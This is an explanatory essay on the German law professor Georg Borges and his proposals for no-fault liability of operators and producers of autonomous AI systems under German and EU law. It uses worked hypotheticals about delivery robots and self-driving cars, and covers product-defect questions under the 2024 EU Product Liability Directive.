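# Georg Borges on civil liability for autonomous systems and AI in German and EU law

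## Who is Georg Borges, and what gap in the law does he address?

Georg Borges is a German professor of civil law and legal informatics, which covers information technology law and the use of computers in legal work. Since 2016 he has written about who should pay when a machine that acts on its own injures a person or damages property. His essay *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge im Straßenverkehr*, on the approval of self-driving cars, describes autonomous systems as able to make and carry out decisions independently because they contain artificial intelligence. Nobody can trace a particular action of such a machine directly to a human decision. This is a problem for German law, which mostly makes people pay for damage caused by their own carelessness. Borges wants to keep that rule and add liability for damage the system causes, even if nobody was careless. The operator would be liable, and so would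 the producer where it has the central role in controlling the risk.

Georg Borges holds the chair of civil law, legal informatics, German and international business law and legal theory at Saarland University. He also directs the university's Institute of Legal Informatics, which works on autonomous systems, data protection, IT security and the digitisation of the courts. The CV in *The legal framework for AI in the European Union* (2025), his slides for a lecture in Tokyo, says he was a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm from 2012 to 2015 and lists two appointments to European Commission expert groups. He advised the EU on the question he writes about as a member of the New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2018 to 2020). The other group dealt with data sharing between businesses (2022 to 2025).

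Borges has also tested the law of autonomous machines in a simulated trial, described by Ehrlich (2024) in *Labor für KI-Recht*, a Saarland University press release. He led the trial within the Industrie 4.0 Legal Testbed, a research project with several million euros from the German economics ministry. Real judges, lawyers and expert witnesses spent months on a case he had invented, about contracts that machines negotiate and conclude without human involvement.

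### Proving a claim under § 823 BGB

The general rule of German tort law is § 823 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB). Under its first paragraph, anyone who unlawfully and either intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or comparable right must compensate that person.

A claimant who relies on this rule must show an injury to one of the listed interests; a purely financial loss does not count. She must identify a defendant and show that this person's act, or failure to act despite a duty to do so, caused the injury. The injury must also be unlawful. This is usually easy to establish where one person has directly hurt another, but where the defendant only made or ran the thing that did the harm, it depends on whether the defendant breached a safety duty. The defendant must also have acted intentionally or negligently, and negligence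 under § 276 BGB means a failure to take reasonable care. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a careful person in the same position would have done, so a defendant is not negligent if such a person could neither foresee nor avoid the harm. The claimant must also prove her loss and its link to the injury. The second paragraph of § 823 also allows a claim for the breach of a statute that protects people like the claimant, but it too requires fault.

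Two properties of AI systems make this hard to satisfy. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) point out that autonomy shifts control from users to producers, and that the systems' errors may be difficult to foresee. The user may therefore have had little influence over the harmful act, while the producer, who had more, may have had no reason to expect it.

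In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot's software mistakes a woman stepping out of a doorway for a shadow, so the robot does not brake, and the collision breaks her wrist. The company that runs the robot had bought a suitable model, installed every update, followed the manual and monitored the fleet. The producer had designed and tested the robot as carefully as anyone in the industry could have. The special liability rules for motor vehicles are assumed not to cover it. The woman can prove the collision and the injury, but her claim under § 823 fails because she cannot identify anyone who was negligent. She has no claim against the robot itself, because it is legally a thing, not a person.

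§ 831 BGB does not help her much either. It makes a principal liable for harm that someone else unlawfully causes while carrying out a task for the principal. The provision applies to "another person", which a robot is not. Even if a court stretched it to cover machines, the principal could avoid liability by showing reasonable care in selection and supervision, and the operator in this example took that care. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the predominant view among German lawyers is that an AI's misconduct cannot be attributed to anyone if no human error can be found in selecting, training, monitoring or using the system.

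If an engineer at the producer had skipped a test that would have revealed the fault, and the only evidence were in the company's own files, the woman would have a good claim but might never be able to prove it. Legislators can address this by requiring the company to disclose its records or by presuming negligence until the company disproves it. Neither measure would help her in the original case, because full disclosure would only confirm that everybody had been careful.

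German and European lawmakers have mostly focused on missing evidence. In a report published by the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia (Justiz NRW), the German state justice ministers' working group "Digitaler Neustart" argued that the typical risks of AI mainly make it harder to clarify and prove how harm came about, rather than increasing the potential for harm. It therefore welcomed the Commission's plan to help claimants through rules of evidence. Borges disagrees about how far such rules go. According to the abstract of his 2023 paper, *The Manufacturer's Liability for AI Systems under Current and Future Law*, the Commission's proposals reduce the gap, especially as regards proof, but "do not close the substantive liability gap existing in fault-based liability".

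The working group's reason is relevant to whether AI is dangerous enough to justify liability without fault, but it does not give the woman in the original example a claim. How many real accidents resemble hers depends partly on the courts. If judges came to treat releasing an unpredictable machine as careless in itself, the substantive gap would shrink without a new statute.

The EU's AI Act does not close the gap. In his lecture slides *Europäische KI- und Datenregulierung* (2023), Borges described the Act as one building block of the legal framework, essentially product safety law with a few additions, and treated liability as a separate part. He estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act.

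The gap also matters to businesses, because an operator who cannot tell what it might owe cannot easily price or insure the risk. To justify its proposed AI Liability Directive, the *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), the European Commission cited a representative survey from 2020 in which liability ranked among the three biggest obstacles to European companies' use of AI.

### Four kinds of liability

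Under fault-based liability, as in § 823, a duty to pay damages arises only if someone acted intentionally or negligently. Strict liability is any liability that does not require fault. Causal liability (Kausalhaftung) is a narrow form of strict liability, and the one Borges favours for autonomous systems. It requires only that the system caused the damage, so the claimant has to prove neither fault nor a defect. Product liability is the producer's liability for damage caused by a defective product. It does not require fault either, but it does require a defect, which is hard to prove.

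| Kind of liability | What the claimant must prove | The woman with the broken wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | An injury, the resulting damage, causation by the defendant's conduct, and intent or negligence | Her claim fails, since nobody was negligent |
| Strict (general term) | Damage, causation and any further condition in the particular rule, but not fault | The result depends on the rule |
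| Causal | Damage, and that the system caused it | Her claim succeeds against whomever the law makes liable |
| Product | Damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage | Her claim succeeds only if she can show a defect |

In the footnotes to *Liability for Autonomous Systems* (2022), his main English text on the subject, Borges traces the term *Kausalhaftung* to an October 1961 decision of the German Federal Court of Justice and to the tort scholar Erwin Deutsch, who treated it as strict liability in the narrow sense. German law already imposes roughly this kind of liability on the keeper of a motor vehicle, the person who has the vehicle at their disposal for their own purposes.

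The boundaries between the categories are less clear in practice. Where courts ease or partly reverse the burden of proof under § 823, the defendant may have to pay because it could not clear itself. *Liability for Autonomous Systems* accepts in a footnote that even § 823 could then be called a form of strict liability. The label matters less than who bears the loss when the cause of an accident remains unknown.

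Germany has a separate statute for product liability, the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz). It transposed a 1985 EU directive in 1989, according to *Reform of EU product liability legislation*, a briefing by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. A new directive of October 2024 replaces the 1985 one. The old rules still apply to products that companies placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains, so they cover the systems in use at the beginning of that month.

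### His writings on liability

Borges began with self-driving cars in Borges (2016), *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos* ("Liability for self-driving cars"), which appeared in the April issue of the journal *Computer und Recht*. He published a conference paper under the same title that year. Judging by his later references to it, the article already used much of his later vocabulary, including the term causal liability, and discussed the controllability of a risk as a leading reason for introducing liability without fault. He returned to that reason in 2022 when deciding whether the operator or the producer should be liable.

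Two years later he moved from cars to autonomous systems in general, with "Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für autonome Systeme" ("The legal framework for autonomous systems") in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), a leading German legal weekly. The article is six pages long (977 to 982), and its outline can be inferred from citations by Borges and others. It uses the term "autonomous system" on the first page, discusses liability by page 979, and names causal liability on page 980. Fifteen footnotes in *Liability for Autonomous Systems* cite the article. Thirteen of them cite its last two pages, mostly where the 2022 text discusses the forms of strict liability and the roles of operator and producer. The article thus seems to have raised the two questions he later treated at length, namely what kind of liability the law needs and who should bear it.

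In 2019, while serving on the Commission's expert group, he contributed "New liability concepts: The potential of insurance and compensation funds" to a volume from the Münster Colloquia, a series on EU law and the digital economy. He then turned to product liability. For the online commentary on IT law that he edits with Marc Hilber, he wrote the sections on §§ 2 and 3 of the Product Liability Act, which define a product and a defect. The commentary is on the reading list for his 2021 course *Zivilrechtliche Aspekte der Künstlichen Intelligenz*. In *AI systems and product liability*, Borges (2021) addressed computer scientists as well as lawyers at the International Conference for Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) in São Paulo. That paper covers, among other things, when a system's misbehaviour amounts to a defect.

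The fullest statement of his position is in *Law and Technology in a Global Digital Society* (2022), a book he edited with Christoph Sorge. Its seventeen chapters fall into four parts, on artificial intelligence, data protection, IT security and legal tech (the use of software for legal work). In their chapters, Tatsuhiko Inatani examines how autonomous machines affect the theory of criminal law, Irmak Erdoğan discusses predictive policing, and Sonja Oleownik explains who bears the loss when criminals empty a bank account by phishing. The editors intended the book for lawyers and for officials and company staff responsible for technology.

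Borges wrote three of the book's chapters, two of them on autonomous systems. "A Legal Framework for Autonomous Systems" opens the book and surveys civil and commercial law. According to its abstract, the necessary changes go far beyond adjusting details, because they raise the question of what role machines have in law at all. The narrower "Liability for Autonomous Systems" examines German and European law with the stated aim of helping to develop an adequate liability regime. It concentrates on the concept of liability and its addressee, the person the law requires to pay. His third chapter covers IT security in networked industry.

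Borges returned to liability in 2023 with two articles in *Computer Law Review International*, both responding to the Commission's proposals of September 2022. The February article, *Liability for AI Systems Under Current and Future Law* (Borges, 2023), gave an overview of the proposed AI Liability Directive. The April article on manufacturers, which contains the finding about the substantive gap, also covered the proposed new Product Liability Directive.

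His more recent lectures have mainly covered other subjects. The Tokyo slides of 2025 are chiefly about the AI Act, and Borges (2026), in *KI-Werkzeuge im Jurastudium*, advised law students in Heidelberg on working with chatbots. But the Tokyo slides still include the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 among the legal challenges of AI. The press reports cited at the start of *Liability for Autonomous Systems* also cover that accident.

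## Who should pay when an autonomous system does harm and nobody was at fault?

Borges thinks whoever controls the risk should pay. He would place causal liability, which doesn't require fault, primarily on the operator. The producer would bear it only if it plays the central role in controlling the system's risks "instead of the operator", according to the abstract of "Liability for Autonomous Systems" on the publisher's page for *Law and Technology in a Global Digital Society*.

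### Why control matters

The gap in fault-based liability does not by itself justify making anybody else pay. A legislator who wants to close it needs a reason to hold a particular party liable, and for Borges that reason is the party's ability to control the risk. In a footnote to *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, he cites two German works from 1910 that support this idea and names two later critics of it, Blaschczok and Köndgen.

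Nobody steers an autonomous system at the moment of the accident, so control has to mean control over the conditions in which it acts, such as where and when it runs, who maintains it, what software it uses and when somebody takes it out of service. A hospital that sends a transport robot down a corridor during visiting hours could have sent it at night. The hospital may not have been negligent, but unlike the visitor whom the robot knocks over, it chose to expose visitors to the robot and it benefits from the robot's work.

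The operator usually has this kind of control, but not always. For example, the producer of a household's robot mower might set its routes, replace its software overnight and be able to shut it down remotely, while the household can only choose when it runs. Under Borges's test, the producer would then be more likely to be liable than the household. If a factory trains a robot on its own data and adjusts its settings every week, the factory would be more likely to be liable than the robot's producer.

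### Vehicles, animals and buildings

German law already contains several rules for people who keep dangerous things, and Borges examines three of them as possible models.

The first is § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG). The keeper of a motor vehicle must pay if its operation kills or injures a person or damages property. The claimant does not have to prove negligence or a defect. The keeper is not liable if force majeure caused the accident or, in most cases, if somebody took the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent. Borges already held in his 2016 article that this liability also covers self-driving cars. According to Diestel's *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, the summary of a Heidelberg doctoral thesis, German legal writers are unanimous on this point.

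Animals are an obvious comparison for a machine that acts on its own. Under the first sentence of § 833 BGB, the keeper of an animal pays for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. German courts require that the harm come from the animal's own unpredictable behaviour, as when a horse bolts. A similar rule for machines would make the operator pay when the machine's own choice of action caused the damage. *Liability for Autonomous Systems* discusses liability for animals in several countries, including France, the United States and England. Borges cites German writers who disagree about whether the comparison works, with Brunotte and Sosnitza on one side and Grützmacher on the other. Mayrhofer's book *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023) later compared liability for people, animals and machines.

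The second sentence of § 833 makes an exception for working animals. If a domestic animal serves the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, the keeper can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care or that such care would not have prevented the harm. The exception covers a farmer's cow but not a horse that someone rides for pleasure. The Reichstag added it in 1908, chiefly for farmers, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld it in 2009 in a decision that Borges cites.

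If the exception applied to machines, it would treat the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner more harshly than a logistics company with five hundred delivery robots. The woman with the broken wrist in the earlier example would again get nothing, because the company that ran the robot had been careful. In his abstract, Borges does not distinguish between private and commercial operators.

Under § 836 BGB, the possessor of land is liable for harm caused when a building collapses, or parts of it come loose, because of faulty construction or poor maintenance. The law presumes that the possessor was negligent, but the possessor can escape liability by proving reasonable care. According to a footnote in the chapter, the rule's general purpose is to solve problems of evidence. Several writers have discussed it in connection with autonomous systems, where a careful operator with good records would still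 escape liability.

The vehicle rule is therefore the closest to Borges's proposal. Under that rule, the Road Traffic Act caps the keeper's liability, and compulsory insurance spreads the cost over all keepers. In Borges's abstract, causal liability would apply only to autonomous systems, and to producers only where they have the central role in controlling the risk. The abstract mentions neither a cap nor a minimum level of danger, so on those terms alone the same rule would cover a robot mower and a driverless lorry.

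### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

Borges opens the chapter with the 2018 death in Arizona involving a self-driving Uber car. Suppose a similar accident happened in a German city. A ride-hailing company keeps the car, and an employee sits at the wheel. The pedestrian survives but needs care costing €3 million. Neither the company, the employee nor the producer was careless, and nobody can prove that the car was defective.

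| Who might owe damages | Rule | When they owe nothing | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | § 7 StVG | Force majeure, or usually unauthorised use | €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property, per accident |
| Driver | § 18 StVG | The driver proves that he was not at fault | Same as the keeper |
| Keeper's insurer | § 115 of the Insurance Contract Act | In general, neither keeper nor driver is liable | The insured sum, by law at least €7.5 million for injury and €1.3 million for property |
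| Producer | § 1 of the Product Liability Act | The claimant cannot prove a defect | €85 million for death and injury from the same defect; for property, the claimant bears the first €500 |

§ 12 StVG doubles the liability caps for keeper and driver when an automated driving function causes the damage. None of the statutory caps applies to a negligence claim under § 823 BGB.

The company owes the full €3 million as keeper. The car's mistake is not force majeure because, as Diestel explains, a steering error does not come from outside. The keeper would remain liable even if driving software never made a mistake, since a small child might still cause an accident by running into the road. An unavoidable hacker attack, however, can relieve the keeper of liability. If the pedestrian had been careless, § 9 StVG would reduce her claim. If she had died, her family could have claimed funeral costs,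 lost maintenance and a sum for their grief under § 10.

The employee counts as the driver even though the car was steering, because § 1a StVG extends the term to anyone who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to control the car. He must therefore prove that he was not at fault, which may depend on how quickly he had to take over. According to Borges's 2020 article on vehicle approval, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had asked for a reaction time of 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin, but legal writers expect the driver to take over as fast as the situation allows, with no extra time to get over the shock. The employee reacted as fast as anyone could, so he owes nothing.

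When a car needs no driver, § 18 applies to no one. Diestel would still require the person who orders the trip to check the car for obvious faults and not to interfere with the controls.

In practice the pedestrian would claim from the company's insurer, which she can sue directly. According to *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, the insurer can recover the money from the keeper or driver only in exceptional circumstances. It could generally recover from the producer only if the car was defective. The producer of such a car must also make a binding declaration that it meets the technical requirements of § 1a, including the ability to obey traffic rules. Borges criticised this provision in 2020 because the statute does not specify the consequences of a wrong declaration.

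The insurer therefore bears the loss and passes it on to vehicle keepers through premiums. Causal liability for the producer would make little difference to this pedestrian, who gets her €3 million anyway, but it would allow the cost to be shifted to the producer without anyone having to find a defect. It would also help people whose losses exceed the cap on the keeper's liability.

Borges's 2020 article deals with vehicle approval rather than damages, but it contains a further reason to look at the producer. Approval covers a vehicle type, or a single vehicle, as it stands at the time of approval, he wrote, while manufacturers keep updating the driving software. Under the rules he examined, a change to the vehicle required a new approval or an amendment to the old one. For new map data, he wrote, the authority can check in advance that the car has a suitable updating mechanism, but new driving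 software raises the question of whether the approval still holds. He thought lawmakers would probably also need a system for monitoring the safety of cars in use. A producer who can change how a car drives years after selling it has kept much of the control on which Borges's liability argument depends.

A robotic arm that serves coffee at a railway station could swing too far and cause a passer-by the same injuries as the car caused the pedestrian. She would need the same €3 million. The arm has no keeper under § 7 StVG, and compulsory motor insurance does not cover it. If the company that runs the arm was careful and nobody can prove a defect, she gets nothing, like the woman whom the delivery robot hit. Under Borges's rule the company would owe her the €3 million, although a small business without insurance might be unable to pay it.

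### Is the existing law enough?

The German state justice ministers' working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, rejects such liability. In *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the group says the Commission's 2022 proposals give no reason to depart from the principles of German liability law. It adds that, even apart from those proposals, Germany still does not need to make producers and operators of AI strictly liable where there is neither fault nor a defect. The group's earlier report of April 2019, published by Justiz NRW (2019), has a chapter on autonomous driving and twelve pages on strict liability.

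Borges replies with the distinction he drew in 2023 between problems of proof and a gap in the substantive law. Rules of evidence would not give the passer-by a claim against a coffee company that had been careful, because there would be no fault to prove.

Diestel makes a more detailed case for leaving the law unchanged, though only for cars. Diestel argues that the victim of a driverless car is no less protected than the victim of a human driver. Because insurers can settle among themselves who finally bears the loss, Diestel sees no need for a separate strict liability of the producer. This is convincing for the pedestrian, but it depends on § 7 StVG and compulsory insurance, neither of which protects the passer-by. Diestel even recommends combining keeper liability, compulsory insurance and recourse against the producer as a starting point for rules outside road traffic, which is close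 to Borges's position on operators.

They still disagree about whether a producer should pay for harm done by a car in which nobody can find a defect, as do two better-known scholars of liability law, Gerhard Wagner and Herbert Zech. Diestel reports that Wagner wants to keep the present system for self-driving cars and opposes a strict liability for producers modelled on the keeper's. Diestel places Zech close to Borges, citing Zech's chapter in Gless and Seelmann's *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016).

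### Would it deter useful machines?

Another objection is that strict liability may discourage useful technology. Germany made car keepers liable without fault in 1909, when cars were still rare, and motoring still grew. This is reassuring, though we don't know how fast it would have grown under a milder rule. Spindler (2016) noted in lecture slides on self-driving cars that nobody can write perfect software. Some accidents will therefore happen however careful producers and operators are, and causal liability would make the price of a machine reflect the cost of those accidents.

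Borges's rule is harder to defend where a machine replaces a person. If a waiter spills hot coffee on a passer-by through no fault of his own, the café owner owes her nothing in tort. If a robotic arm does the same, Borges's rule would make the owner pay. The owner might then keep the waiter even if the arm caused fewer accidents. Cars do not raise this problem, since the keeper is liable whether a person or a computer is driving. For other machines, the size of the problem depends on the cost of insurance. Restricting the producer's liability to cases of central control would spare some producers, but the café owner would still be liable.

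### Who is the operator?

German courts have had more than a century to work out who counts as the keeper of a vehicle, but the term "operator" has no comparable history. Gless and Janal (2016), who proposed an operator's liability for driverless cars, excluded maintenance technicians, companies that only program updates, and suppliers of data on road surfaces or weather. In their view, these people generally just assist whoever is responsible for the proper operation of the car as a whole. They also distinguished the operator from a mere producer. Borges was not satisfied, and in a footnote he describes their proposal as strict liability of an "undefined 'operator'".

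The European Parliament's 2020 proposal divided the role of operator between a front-end operator, who controls the use of the system, and a back-end operator, who supplies data and continuously defines the system's features. In a set of lecture slides, Schrader (2021) applied this scheme to a road accident. The driver and the keeper were both front-end operators and the producer was a back-end operator, so a single car could have three operators.

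Borges separates the terms "operator" and "producer" and uses control to decide when the producer is liable. This avoids calling a carmaker an operator, but a court still has to decide who has the central role. With a driverless taxi, the taxi company chooses the streets and hours, the carmaker writes the driving software, and a third firm may supply the maps. An injured pedestrian cannot know how the companies divided these tasks.

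It would therefore matter to the pedestrian whether the operator stops being liable once the producer has the central role. The phrase "instead of the operator" could suggest that the operator does, although the abstract also describes the producer as an addressee in addition to the operator. For cars, Borges seems to have wanted both to be liable. Diestel lists his 2016 article both among works that keep the keeper's liability and among works that propose a similar liability for the producer. This is easier for the pedestrian, who can claim from the keeper's insurer and leave the companies to argue about control afterwards.

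*Gliederung der Vorlesung Zivilrechtliche Aspekte der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the outline of Borges's 2026 lecture course, lists liability for autonomous systems as the third of six units. The only article on the course's reading list with liability in its title is one Borges wrote in 2025. It covers software and AI under the new Product Liability Directive, where a claim against the producer still depends on a defect.

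## When is an AI system a defective product?

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect. This standard is hard to apply to an AI system that usually works well but occasionally hurts someone. Borges addresses this problem in his 2021 ICAIL paper, "AI systems and product liability". He does not regard a harmful mistake as a defect in itself, whereas Friedrich von Westphalen, a German lawyer who writes on product liability, does. The outcome of many claims against producers depends on which view prevails.

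### Is software a product?

The 1985 Product Liability Directive defines a product as any movable item or electricity. A delivery robot is clearly movable, together with the software inside it. A navigation program that a company downloads, or that runs on the producer's server, is harder to classify. In the late 1980s, Lord Cockfield, answering for the European Commission, told Gijs de Vries, a member of the European Parliament, that the Directive covered software. But only the courts can give a binding interpretation of a directive, and legal writers continued to disagree. Judging by a footnote in *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, Borges counts software as a product in his commentary on § 2 of the Product Liability Act. Most of the writers he cites in that footnote agree, but Oechsler and Frietsch do not.

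A 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice raised a new doubt about whether software can be a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. Gerhard Wagner discussed the ruling in his chapter on software in *Smart Products* (2022), a conference volume edited by Sebastian Lohsse, Reiner Schulze and Dirk Staudenmayer. Software also consists of information, but a robot's software directly controls where the robot goes, whereas a reader can decide not to follow a newspaper's advice.

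### Does one harmful act prove a defect?

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a court must consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use the producer could reasonably expect and when the product came onto the market. The public's expectations count, not those of the particular victim. Lerch, in *All Agents Created Equal?*, reports that some writers call this an empty formula because it does not help courts find the right level of safety.

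Two judgments of the German Federal Court of Justice suggest different tests for a defect. In 1995 the court held that a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a fine crack was defective, since consumers expect bottles without such cracks even if no bottler can detect every one. In 2009 it considered a BMW whose side airbags had inflated after the car hit potholes. The court did not treat the misfire as decisive but asked whether the manufacturer could have built a safer system with the technology of the time and at reasonable cost and, if not, whether it should have warned drivers.

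The bottle case supports von Westphalen's view. Nobody expects a delivery robot to drive into a pedestrian, and the pedestrian cannot know how the robot reached its decision. The same software usually runs in every robot of a series, so one accident can reveal a weakness in thousands of machines.

The airbag case is closer to Borges's view. Machine learning only approximates the right behaviour, as Lerch explains, and a producer cannot test a self-driving car in every traffic situation. If every harmful error were a defect, the producer would in effect be liable for causation alone, although the Directive also requires a defect. Borges does want causal liability for some producers, but wants legislators to introduce it.

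Borges does set a minimum in another footnote in *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, where he writes that the safety the public may expect of an automated vehicle includes at least the ability to obey traffic rules. Because this standard concerns what the vehicle can do in general, a car without that ability would be defective even before it hurt anyone, but a single violation might not show that a car is defective.

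### Comparing the delivery robot with people and other robots

Suppose the robot that broke the woman's wrist belongs to a fleet that replaced bicycle couriers. The couriers injured ten pedestrians per million deliveries, and the robots injure four. Any courier would have seen the woman step out of the doorway. A rival's robot has a heat sensor that would have detected her, but its software is worse in other situations, and it injures six people per million deliveries.

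| Yardstick | Comparison | Is the robot defective? |
|---|---|---|
| Human couriers overall | 10 injuries per million deliveries, against 4 for the robot | No |
| A human courier at that doorway | The courier would have stopped | Yes |
| The rival robot overall | 6 injuries per million deliveries, against 4 | No |
| The rival robot at that doorway | The heat sensor would have detected her | Possibly, though a better rival product is not enough by itself |
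| The producer's design choices | The producer could have added a heat sensor | It depends on what the sensor costs and prevents |

Average performance alone is a poor test, because a robot could hit everyone who steps out of a doorway and still pass if it did well enough elsewhere. But if the robot has to match a person in every situation, its producer gets no credit for the six injuries per million deliveries that it avoids. That test also comes closest to treating misbehaviour as a defect, so it is hard to reconcile with Borges's position.

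Comparing an AI system with other systems raises different problems. The first robot on the market has no competitor to be compared with, and later the best robot could make all the others look defective. Article 6 of the 1985 Directive partly prevents the second problem by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out afterwards.

The standard closest to the airbag judgment is the one based on the producer's design choices. Lerch describes the usual test, which compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. Suppose a robot makes 50,000 deliveries in its lifetime and a heat sensor would prevent one injury per million deliveries. The sensor would prevent 0.05 injuries per robot, so if an average injury costs €20,000, the expected saving is €1,000 per robot. A producer would find it hard to defend leaving out a €150 sensor, while a €3,000 sensor would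 cost more than it saved. A court would not rely on such a calculation alone, especially where people could die, but it shows what the parties would argue about.

The example also shows how close this test comes to negligence. A careful producer would probably have fitted the €150 sensor anyway. If only the €3,000 sensor was available, the producer may have been careful without it and the robot may not be defective, in which case the woman gets nothing under either rule.

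Engineers can write explicit safety rules into the software or let it learn the right behaviour from data. Lerch argues that the law in effect requires explicit rules to work correctly where safety depends on them, but may accept some inaccuracy from machine learning. A producer could then face a milder standard by choosing the technique that is harder to check. Lerch therefore asks whether the law might sometimes require explicit rules. For the delivery robot, this could mean a separate emergency brake that does not depend on what the learned software detects.

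### Proof and undiscoverable defects

To prove a defect under the 1985 Directive, the woman may have to pay an expert to examine software she does not have. Statistics can sometimes help. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had an unusually high risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the series as defective without proof that the particular device had failed. The Court stressed how dependent patients are on these devices, so the ruling may not help someone hit by a delivery robot.

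Even if the claimant proves a defect, the producer can avoid liability through the development risk defence, by showing that the science and technology of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Federal Court of Justice refused to apply this defence in the exploding bottle case, because bottlers knew that cracks occurred even though they could not find each one. A producer of image-recognition software likewise knows that it will sometimes fail, without knowing when. If knowing the general risk is enough to exclude the defence, as it was for the bottle, the defence would rarely help AI producers. It would help them much more if courts asked whether anyone could have foreseen the particular type of mistake. According to its abstract, *Development risks defence in the digital age* examines whether the defence suits products with AI at all.

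### Systems that learn after sale

Under the 1985 Directive, whether a product is defective generally depends on the time when the producer puts it into circulation. Under Article 7, the producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist at that time. This works for simple products such as kettles, but a robot can learn dangerous behaviour after delivery.

Borges examined this problem in "Liability for self-learning smart products", his chapter in *Smart Products*. The chapter's outline treats machine learning as part of the manufacturing process and considers systems that go through several such processes because different people train them. Suppose a logistics company trains its robots on its own routes and they learn to cut across a playground. The company has helped shape the robots' behaviour, but it may never have sold or supplied them to anyone. In a section headed "Gap in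 product liability", Borges asks whether such operators are manufacturers.

He also asks whether the ability to change is itself a defect. If it is, every system that keeps learning is defective from the day of sale, even one that only becomes safer. If it is not, the producer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. One answer is to look at the limits the producer set on learning, because a robot that can learn a faster route but cannot switch off its own brakes differs from one with no such limits. The later parts of the chapter cover strict liability, the manufacturer's duty to manage risks, and the monitoring duties of manufacturers and operators.

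### What does the 2024 Directive change?

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles the first of Borges's questions by including software in its definition of a product, whether the customer buys it on a device, downloads it or uses it over the internet. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example. It also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so the horseradish problem may return when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. A court would have to decide whether the software was defective or merely supplied bad information.

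A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Recital 32 goes further and states that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". For such products, this is close to von Westphalen's view. But recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles, which still require a defect.

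The Directive also does not specify whether to judge an AI system against a person, another system or the producer's design options. According to *Again on the defect of the product*, a Spanish analysis of Article 7, the test leaves room for weighing risk against utility, although Article 7 does not list this among the relevant circumstances. The argument about the heat sensor could therefore also arise under the new law.

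The new rules on updates solve much of the problem with changes after sale. If the manufacturer can still supply updates, the product remains under its control, and the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but it is not liable if the owner does not install the update.

Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, also regards the manufacturer's control as crucial. The article argues that the provision on learning should apply to generative AI rather than to systems whose behaviour stays the same after deployment. This distinction is awkward because many generative models also stay the same until their producers update them. Izquierdo Grau also considers the Directive's ten-year limit on liability unsuitable for products that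 keep changing. The Directive partly addresses this problem, since a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period and continuous learning can cause one (recital 40), but small changes over many years may never amount to a substantial modification.

Operators can now become manufacturers if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. This could cover the logistics company if it retrained its robots thoroughly. If it merely let them learn as the manufacturer intended, it would probably remain an operator.

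The biggest change for the woman concerns evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's records of the collision and earlier test results. If the producer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused her injury. A robot that drives into a clearly visible pedestrian may well meet the last condition.

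If the claimant establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes causation. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The producer can rebut all these presumptions. It might show, for example, that the robot was as safe as the public could expect, which again raises the question of what standard to judge its safety by.

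The Directive also covers more kinds of damage. Claimants can recover for medically recognised psychological harm and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. It also removes the €500 threshold for property damage and the optional cap on total liability. But if the robot wrecks a machine that a company uses only for business, the company cannot recover that loss under the Directive.

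The development risk defence remains, but the producer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control, not just when it went on sale. Reports of earlier accidents could therefore defeat the defence. Member states may exclude it for particular categories of products if they can justify this in the public interest.

The September 2022 draft already contained most of these ideas. The abstract of Borges's April 2023 article on that draft and the proposed AI Liability Directive identifies a "need for more ambitious legislative acts". The final Directive still gives the injured person no claim if everyone was careful and the system was not defective. The blog post *Product Liability in the Age of AI* gives the example of an autonomous machine that injures someone on a building site, and recommends adding "truly" strict liability for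 particularly dangerous products.

### The German implementing law

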